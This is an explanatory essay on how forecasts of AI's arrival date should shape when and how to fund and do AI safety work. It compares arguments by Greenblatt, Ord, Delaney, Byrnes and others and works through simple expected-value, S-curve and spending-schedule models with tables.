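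According to Wiblin, Ord agreed in the interview that work for short timelines is more concrete and more neglected. They disagree more about how far those advantages justify moving people away from work for long timelines.

Greenblatt's other reason is the one mentioned earlier, that work aimed at short timelines transfers better than work aimed at long ones. To see how much this matters, suppose that a unit of work aimed at early AI does 1 unit of good if AI comes early and 0.7 if it comes late. A unit aimed at late AI does 1 unit of good if AI comes late and 0.2 if it comes early. If p is the chance of early arrival, aiming early is better when

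p + 0.7(1 − p) > 0.2p + (1 − p)

which holds whenever p is more than 27%. A person who thinks early AI is the less likely outcome could still sensibly aim at it, because they lose little by being wrong.

This calculation assumes that both kinds of work do the same amount of good if AI arrives when they expect it to, but slow-acting work usually aims to do more. If the work aimed at late AI did 4 units of good there instead of 1, aiming early would be better only when p is above 80%. Good transfer is therefore more likely to decide the choice between similar research projects than between a research project and a movement that could grow for decades.

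Greenblatt gives no examples of transfer, and how much work transfers probably varies a lot. A safety plan written for one company's current models might be obsolete in five years, while the people who wrote it would have gained skills they could use for longer. Forethought agrees that work on short timelines builds a community of researchers who can turn to other problems if AI takes longer, but adds that some preparation for long timelines has to start now.

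Preparing for early AI can also harm later work. Cotton-Barratt worried that a large effort might give the impression that AI was certain to come soon. If it didn't, the people involved would look foolish and find it harder to draw attention to AI arriving later. He thought they could guard against this. Greenblatt says that people working on short timelines shouldn't ignore how their work affects longer ones.

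People who focus on short timelines can still support work to grow the community of people concerned with the long-term future. In another comment, Greenblatt argued that funders put too little into this work, especially retreats, though he was less sure about outreach to undergraduates and school pupils. Retreats suit short timelines better than school outreach does, because a retreat can change what an experienced adult works on within months, whereas a school pupil may need ten years to reach a position of influence.

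Which timelines to focus on also depends on a person's position. Delaney argues in *What timelines to act on* that people at leading AI companies and in key government roles should focus more on very short timelines, and high-school students on longer ones, even if they all hold the same forecast. A student can do little about AI that arrives next year, while an official who influences AI policy today may have lost that influence by 2045.

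### When greater risk means greater leverage

Greenblatt's claim that riskier scenarios offer more leverage depends on how great the risk is, as he acknowledges. If catastrophe is unlikely on long timelines, there is little to prevent, so early scenarios deserve more effort. But someone who thinks catastrophe is almost certain on short timelines can conclude that effort spent on early scenarios is mostly wasted, and that people should prepare for later ones, where they might succeed.

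An S-shaped curve shows when each argument holds. Let x stand for how well prepared the world is, relative to the difficulty of the problem, and let the chance of success be

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

A small improvement hardly helps when preparation is very poor, because many other things would still go wrong, or when it is very good, because success is likely anyway. The curve's slope is P × (1 − P), so it is steepest when the chance of success, P, is 50%. The table shows how much an improvement of 0.1 in x adds to the chance of success for three invented views of the risk.

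| View | Chance of success if AI is early | Chance of success if AI is late | Gain if early | Gain if late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 90% | 98% | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Moderate | 35% | 65% | 2.3 points | 2.3 points |
| Pessimist | 2% | 20% | 0.2 points | 1.6 points |

The optimist should favour early scenarios by more than 4 to 1, and the pessimist should favour late ones by about 8 to 1. When success is more likely on late timelines, as it is for all three, the early scenario offers more leverage exactly when the average risk of failure across the two scenarios is below 50%, so Greenblatt's argument works under that condition. Under the 2022 paper's guesses of a 50% chance of success if AI arrives immediately and 80% if it arrives after thirty years, the same improvement would help about 1.6 times as much in the early scenario.

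*Success without dignity*, a forum essay about how the world might avoid an AI takeover, places humanity on the steep part of the S-curve. It argues that events could go many different ways, so every improvement in the situation raises the odds of success. If that is true in both early and late scenarios, the S-curve gives little reason to focus on either, and the choice depends on other differences between them.

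One of those differences is the size of the field. The table assumes that a unit of work improves x by the same amount in both scenarios, but with logarithmic returns it improves x by less when many other people are working on the problem. The full weight for direct work is then proportional to

P × (1 − P) × n/r

where n and r have the same meaning as in Cotton-Barratt's model. His model corresponds to the middle of the S-curve, where the chance of success rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of total work. Under his median guess, ten times as much work goes into the problem if AI comes late. That more than cancels the pessimist's 8 to 1 preference for late scenarios and leaves early ones slightly ahead, by 1.2 to 1. To justify direct work on late scenarios, the pessimist would need a smaller difference in the size of the field, or a high enough probability that AI comes late.

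A funder who finds the optimist and the pessimist equally credible should average the gains under each view, not the chances of success. Averaging the chances gives 46% for early AI and 59% for late AI, which wrongly suggests almost equal leverage because both are near the middle of the curve. The average gain is 0.55 points for early AI and 0.9 points for late AI, so late scenarios offer 1.6 times as much leverage before accounting for the field's growth. Nearly all of that leverage comes from the chance that the pessimist is right. If growth makes the total amount of work ten times as large in the late scenario, early scenarios offer about six times as much leverage.

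## Acting now, waiting, or dividing the effort

If AI comes late, people will have more time to prepare for it, so perhaps they can leave slow-acting work until later. A commenter on Delaney's essay about which timelines to act on concluded that people should do the work for short timelines now and the work for long timelines later, if there is still time. Forecasts alone can't answer this objection, because someone who makes it can accept that AI will probably come late and that slow work would then be very valuable, but still deny that the work has to start today.

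### A choice over two periods

A simple model has two periods. AI arrives at the end of the first with probability p, and otherwise at the end of the second. A funder can complete one project in each period. The fast project is worth F units if the funder finishes it before AI arrives. The slow project helps only if AI arrives at the end of the second period. In that case, it is worth V units if it starts in the second period and kV if it starts in the first.

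| Order | Value if AI comes early | Value if AI comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Fast project first | F | F + V |
| Slow project first | 0 | F + kV |

If postponing the slow project doesn't reduce its value, k is 1. Both orders then give the same result when AI comes late, but doing the fast project first gives an extra F when AI comes early. Starting with the fast project is therefore better by pF, whatever V is. Even if the slow project were worth 1,000 units and AI had a 95% chance of coming late, the funder should do the fast project first.

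When an early start makes the slow project more valuable, the funder should begin with it if

(k − 1) × V/F > p / (1 − p)

Suppose the first period lasts 12 years, which is Ord's median, so p is one half. If F and V are equal, the slow project should go first when k is more than 2. For work that compounds, 12 extra years double the result at 5.9% annual growth and roughly triple it at 10%.

Some projects must be done in stages that together take both periods. Postponing such a project makes it worthless, because AI arrives before the last stage. If it is worth W when started on time, it should go first whenever W/F is more than p/(1 − p). At even odds, it only has to be worth more than the fast project.

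The objection can still hold if a unit of safety work has less leverage when AI arrives late. If ten times as much safety work exists by then, each unit counts for a tenth as much, and k has to exceed 11 instead of 2. Work that grows tenfold while the rest of the field also grows tenfold falls just short of that threshold.

The two-period model also assumes that fast work runs out. On Ord's forecast, delaying the funder's original thirty-year project, worth 10 units, by one year lowers its expected value by only 0.06 units. The one-year plan is worth 0.97 units if done now, so it makes sense to do it first. But if another plan worth 1 unit turns up every year, the same argument applies every year. The funder then never starts the slow project and gives up 3.3 units to avoid skipping a single plan worth less than 1. When new fast work keeps appearing, starting the slow project today is slightly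 better than starting it next year.

### What money can't speed up

The size of k depends on whether people could do the same work faster later. Byrnes, in *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, argues that much of the work needs calendar time. Researchers may need years to clear up basic concepts, and more years to persuade everyone else. Engineers have to build, test and rebuild their tools. Hiring ten times as many people doesn't make any of this ten times faster, and a field that hires quickly has to take people with less relevant knowledge, who need training. Early findings can also influence which kind of AI companies build, and once one design is nearly finished, it would be hard for a safer one to catch up.

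Byrnes accepts that some safety work has to wait, since nobody can check the source code of an AI that doesn't exist yet. The disagreement is over how much of the other work can also wait. One reader replied that AI systems might do most of the research before AGI arrives, which would compress decades of human work. That would lower k for many kinds of research, but only if those systems can produce original ideas rather than just run experiments. It would lower k less for work that depends on trust. *We need unhobbled donors*, an essay urging donors to give sooner, points out that organisations ideally need years of good work before policymakers, journalists and AI companies trust them. Forethought gives the example of building a strong AI safety community in China, which would probably take a long time and would matter more if AI comes late.

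### Ord's advice from 2014

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord 2014) describes five effects that make work more valuable at some times than at others. Only one of them, nearsightedness, favours waiting. People see distant threats poorly, so someone who spends a decade on AI safety may discover that they chose the wrong risk or the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have solved it anyway.

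Course setting means checking whether a movement is heading in the right direction and correcting it if not, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement includes education, better organisation and political influence, as long as the gain lasts and needs little upkeep. Growth means investing, fundraising or recruiting to increase the labour available later. Serial depth is the need to finish one stage before starting the next, as when builders add floors to a skyscraper. Ord was least sure about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of suggested starting only a couple of years ahead.

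He concluded that people should put more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could produce ten times as much value. In the two-period model, those guesses correspond to a k below 0.1 for research and about 10 for growth. With F and V equal and no adjustment for leverage, growth should come first unless the chance of early AI is above 90%.

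Ord also suggested that an extra hour of movement building could produce a hundred extra hours of labour later. A hundredfold increase takes 33 years at 15% annual growth and 21 years at 25%. In 2014 he was citing surveys with medians of 2040 and 2050, so there seemed to be enough time. His own median in March 2026 was 12 years away. In 12 years, one hour grows to about 5 at the lower rate and about 15 at the higher. The argument for growth is therefore weaker than when he made it, even if his reasoning is sound.

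He allowed for some early research, because it can show whether a risk is real, attract academics and give a movement something to raise money for. A commenter replying in 2014 went further, arguing that a movement that only talks about doing research will attract people who like to talk about research. The commenter added that people learn things from concrete work that they can't learn from planning, and that the movement might disband before it starts its main task.

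In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum promoted the essay again and asked readers whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the previous decade, at the expense of research. One reader thought so, arguing that the community still lacks the talent and power that big problems demand, and that it had several times drawn people away from projects that were growing well. Another suggested working with The School for Moral Ambition, which encourages people to choose meaningful careers over highly paid ones. A third said their answer rested largely on their belief that people with short timelines dominate the discussion too much. These are the opinions of a few self-selected commenters, none of whom estimated how many researchers the extra growth would have produced or what research the community would have lost.

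### A model of when to spend

Cook and Corlouer treat the question as a problem for a single funder who controls all the money for AI safety. Each year the funder spends an amount x on research and an amount y on influence over AI development. The remaining money, M, earns a return r:

M′ = rM − x − y

Here M′ is the yearly change in M. The funder also has a stock of research, R, and a stock of influence, I:

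R′ = x^η × R^α − δR

I′ = y^ε × I^β × c − κI

The exponents η and ε, which Cook put at 0.3 and 0.2, set how quickly the returns to spending diminish. The exponents α and β determine whether an existing stock makes further gains easier or harder. The value of c falls as more groups compete for influence. The last term in each equation is the yearly loss of relevance, written here so that a positive rate means a loss.

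Research and influence combine into preparedness, Z:

Z = (γR^ρ + (1 − γ)I^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight γ measures how important research is, and ρ measures how well one stock can replace the other. When ρ is 1, extra research can fully make up for missing influence. When ρ is very low, the scarcer stock limits preparedness. If AGI arrives at time t, the chance that it goes well follows the S-shaped curve from the previous section, with l(Z − Z₀) in place of x:

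Q = 1 / (1 + e^(−l(Z − Z₀)))

where l sets the steepness of the curve and Z₀ is the preparedness that gives an even chance of success. The main formula on the paper's web page leaves out the reciprocal and so gives "probabilities" above 1, but the simplified version in the appendix is correct. Finally, the model averages the chance of success over the arrival dates, with a discount rate d:

U = ∫ f(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

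This is the expected value formula used throughout, with the chance of success as the benefit. The best spending schedule maximizes U. On that schedule, the last dollar adds the same amount to U whether the funder spends it on research, spends it on influence or saves it. With η at 0.3, doubling a year's research budget cuts the return on the last dollar by 38%, so spreading spending over many years is better than spending everything in one.

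The table gives the average share of capital that the best schedule spends each year between 2022 and 2030. The figure in brackets is the improvement in U over spending a constant 4% a year, half on research and half on influence.

| Median date for AGI | Safety is easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (38%) | 30% (39%) | 35% (12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (18%) | 12% (15%) | 8% (6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (12%) | 10% (12%) | 5% (2%) |

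Elsewhere in the paper, Cook and Corlouer give somewhat different spending rates for the later hard cases, up to 9% for the 2050 median. Every rate in the table is still above the 1–3% they estimated funders were spending at the time. Later timelines favour saving more, but even with a median 28 years away, the best schedule does some of the work now. When Cook let nearly all the inputs vary, the best schedule with a single change of rate in 2030 was about 8% before the change and 6% after.

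### When saving for a late arrival wins

Saving is the slow-acting option in this model, because saved money grows but has no effect until the funder spends it. With a 2030 median, the best schedule usually spends quickly. Cook and Corlouer found an exception when the chance of success is very low today but rises steeply at a level of preparedness that the funder can reach within a few decades. The exception also requires a low discount rate, and influence must either stay fairly cheap or not matter much.

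In their example, success has a 0.1% chance if AGI arrives immediately. At that point on the S-curve, an extra unit of preparedness raises the chance of success by only 1/250 as much as it would at the middle, where the curve is steepest. The lognormal forecast they use for the 2030 median leaves about a 9% chance that AGI comes after 2042. A unit that helps only in those futures, but at the middle of the curve, is worth more than 20 times as much as a unit that helps only before 2042 at today's slope. So late dates can matter most to the decision even when the forecast has an early median and a fairly narrow spread, if the funder is nearly certain to fail should AGI come early.

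Conversely, even with a 2050 median, the funder should spend heavily now if research can't replace influence and influence will soon fade or become expensive. Cook and Corlouer thought this case deserved more investigation because the opportunity to bet on early AI exists only now.

In a second model, the funder builds up skills, people and trust, then converts them into short-lived direct work. The funder does this most intensely after AGI's most likely arrival date. A commenter on Cook and Corlouer found this strange enough to wonder whether it refuted the model. It happens because capacity keeps growing while the funder waits. If capacity grows by 20% a year and the discount rate is 2%, waiting another year is worthwhile until the chance of AGI arriving in a given year is falling by more than about 18% a year. This calculation ignores diminishing returns, which would spread the work out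 over time.

### How far to trust the results

The model has about 40 inputs, many of which are Cook's quick guesses. It also lacks a proper account of outside research, treats arrival dates as independent of spending, and holds the rate of diminishing returns fixed. The solution method may have found a schedule that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

The funding figures also include the fortune that Bankman-Fried soon lost. Cook started the model with $4 billion for AI safety, assuming that 15% of the effective altruism movement's money would go there. Removing that fortune would roughly halve the starting sum, and halving it lowers U from 0.317 to 0.219. A smaller starting sum can also change the best schedule, because a funder with less money does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the S-curve.

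Another reader, who models giving as a game between several funders, thought the single-funder assumption might be accurate enough but that errors in the model made its numbers unreliable. For example, the value of money spent after a final warning of AGI seemed to depend on whether the model counted in dollars or millions of dollars. Cook replied that the main results assume no such spending. The problem therefore does not affect the table above, but it could affect the paper's estimates that six months' warning would raise U by 36% and a year's warning by 56%.

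An earlier and simpler model gives much lower spending rates. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, the best policy is to invest everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, spend about 3% of capital a year around the median date, and spend less afterwards. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* gives the model's results for other medians. With a median ten years away, the best rate is 5% a year for the first decade. With a median a century away, it is zero for 50 years and then about 1%. These rates are lower partly because the simpler model also assigns value to money left over for other good causes once the danger has passed, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well. Both models favour faster spending when AGI is closer, but for similar forecasts the best rate is 5% in the simpler model and 30% in Cook and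 Corlouer's.

A newer model works on a scale of months. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a developer with a 12-month lead over its rivals chooses when to pause and move computing power into safety research. The extra knowledge that remains useful at a later date, u, is

z = m × δ × R

where m is the productivity of safety research when the pause begins, δ is now the length of the pause, and R is the fraction of the knowledge still useful at date u. A later pause can produce more knowledge, because stronger AI models make researchers more productive, and that knowledge has less time to fade. But an early pause protects more of the models built along the way. Waiting pays only if research becomes more productive and early knowledge would have faded. This is Ord's nearsightedness again, with a condition attached: better tools later are not enough to justify delay if what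 people learn today will last.

### Saving for the intelligence explosion

Philanthropists have recently revived the case for saving, on different grounds. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, MacAskill and Tom Davidson discuss the possibility that donors' investments will grow 10 to 100 times as AI advances. They make the case for spending most of the money during an intelligence explosion, when AI rapidly improves AI, rather than before it. On this view, donors could still buy a great deal of useful AI labour as AGI arrives, so its arrival is not a deadline for spending.

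*Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) reports that MacAskill's draft estimate was for a large donor to give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N argues for 30–50%. Many future donors already hold shares in AI companies, so their money will grow as fast as the large donor's. In Carol N's example, a donor could give $1 billion this year and supply half of the funding, or wait for a tenfold return and give $10 billion when others are giving $1 trillion a year. With logarithmic returns, giving now would do about 70 times as much good. But that assumes the whole $1 trillion would go to the same kind of work. If only 1% of it did, the donor's $10 billion would again be half the total, and the two options would be equally good.

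Carol N also thinks that donors get better at giving through practice, and that new organisations need time to find out what works. MacAskill partly agrees. In a passage Carol N quotes, he says that spending that helps a donor give more money, more effectively, at the crucial time will often look best. Both therefore support funding some growth work now. They disagree mainly about how much good work there is to fund and how much influence human donors will have later.

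### What should change the plan

Delaney notes that people can usually move from short-timeline work to long-timeline work more easily than the reverse, because if AI arrives late, they still have time to make a new plan. This flexibility is called option value. He makes an exception for work such as community building, which nobody can rush at the end. Such work can also have option value, because it can build the general-purpose resources Ord describes, such as money, trained people and political influence, which remain useful if the threat differs from what anyone expected.

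A funder can also stay flexible by paying for a slow project one year at a time. On the four curves with a 12-year median, the funder of a thirty-year project should expect to make only about 15 of the 30 payments before AI arrives. The unspent money is valuable only if the funder gets enough warning to use it before then, or if money can still help after AI arrives.

For a movement deciding whether to keep recruiting or turn its members to lasting direct work, the growth rate is a useful signal. Waiting another year adds growth, g, but risks losing everything if AI arrives during that year, which has probability h. Waiting is better if

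(1 + g) × (1 − h) > 1

The hazard rate in Ord's forecast averages 3.5% a year for the next three years, peaks at about 6.7% between years 5 and 12, and averages 1.8% from then until year 100. A movement growing by 10% a year could justify more recruiting throughout that period. It could not do so on Kokotajlo's forecast, where the hazard is about 15% a year between 2029 and 2033. If the wider field grows by 20% a year and dilutes each member's contribution, the movement would need to grow by about 28% a year to justify more recruiting, even at Ord's peak hazard. The rule compares growth with hazard only one year ahead, so it can miss a case where a few dangerous years are worth waiting through.

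A funder therefore has reason to move towards direct work if evidence suggests that AI is closer, if the movement grows more slowly, or if everyone else's work grows faster. A year without transformative AI is a weaker reason to move away from direct work, because progress during that year may have raised the chance that transformative AI arrives the next year.

### Why a community should divide its effort

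One person can rarely prepare well for every date, but a community can. Suppose that a share s of its effort goes to scenarios where AI comes early and the rest to scenarios where it comes late. With logarithmic returns in each, the expected value is

A × ln(s) + B × ln(1 − s)

where A is the probability of an early arrival multiplied by how much is at stake in that case, and B is the same product for a late arrival. The best value of s is A/(A + B). On Ord's forecast there is about a 60% chance that AI arrives within 20 years, so if the stakes are equal the community should put 60% of its effort into those scenarios.

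The community divides its effort because the best opportunities in each scenario run out, not because it dislikes risk. A group that cares only about expected value would do the same. One person can't use up the best opportunities, so they should work wherever the next unit of work does the most good. If the community currently puts 80% of its effort into early scenarios, a newcomer of average ability would do 2.7 times as much good preparing for late ones, but someone who is four times better at early work should still do early work.

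However, not everyone can follow the same advice. In a community of 1,000 people, only 200 would have to switch from preparing for early AI to slower-acting work to change the split from 80:20 to 60:40. If everyone switched, nobody would be preparing for early AI.

According to a writer who had recently spoken with him, Greenblatt gave dates after 2036 about 40% of the weight in decisions. If his weights correspond to A and B, the community should spend about 40% of its effort on those dates, although Greenblatt advises most people to focus on short timelines. The share would be lower if the weights don't include the extra leverage he sees in early work.

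The case for dividing effort is weaker when work has to reach a threshold to be effective. A movement too small to survive achieves nothing, for example. A funder at the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a little more effort adds almost nothing, may do better to concentrate on the futures in which the work can succeed.

### The dispute over the present balance

In his March 2026 essay, Ord urged governments and academics to do more to hedge against early AI. But he thought people already working on AI safety were hedging strongly, and might even be betting on AI arriving early. In his view, they were probably underrating work that takes five years or more to produce benefits, though he wasn't sure, because it is hard to know everything the community is working on.

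A commenter on that essay disagreed, arguing that the community hedges poorly against early AI because it does too much alignment research and too little work on slowing AI down. The shorter the timelines, the less likely researchers are to solve alignment in time. The commenter also complained that many people study other problems on the assumption that AI will come late, and had seen almost no reports on how to solve those problems if it came early.

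Ord and the commenter could both be right. Alignment researchers might concentrate too much on the next few years while people studying other problems assume they have decades. More work on slowing AI down could fit both views, since a delay would also give slow-acting work more time.

Spending data don't show how AI safety work is divided across timelines. akrolsmir, who runs the funding platform Manifund, estimated total spending on AI safety in 2025 at between $100 million and $500 million, about a thousandth of spending on frontier AI, but didn't break it down by timeline. Cook and Corlouer sorted $243.5 million of Open Philanthropy's AI grants up to 2022 into $132 million for research and $111 million for influence, but either kind of work can take effect quickly or slowly. Delaney suggested that someone analyse how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline. Anyone who does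 will have to decide how to count work that serves several timelines, such as a doctorate that produces a useful paper in its second year and a senior researcher ten years later.
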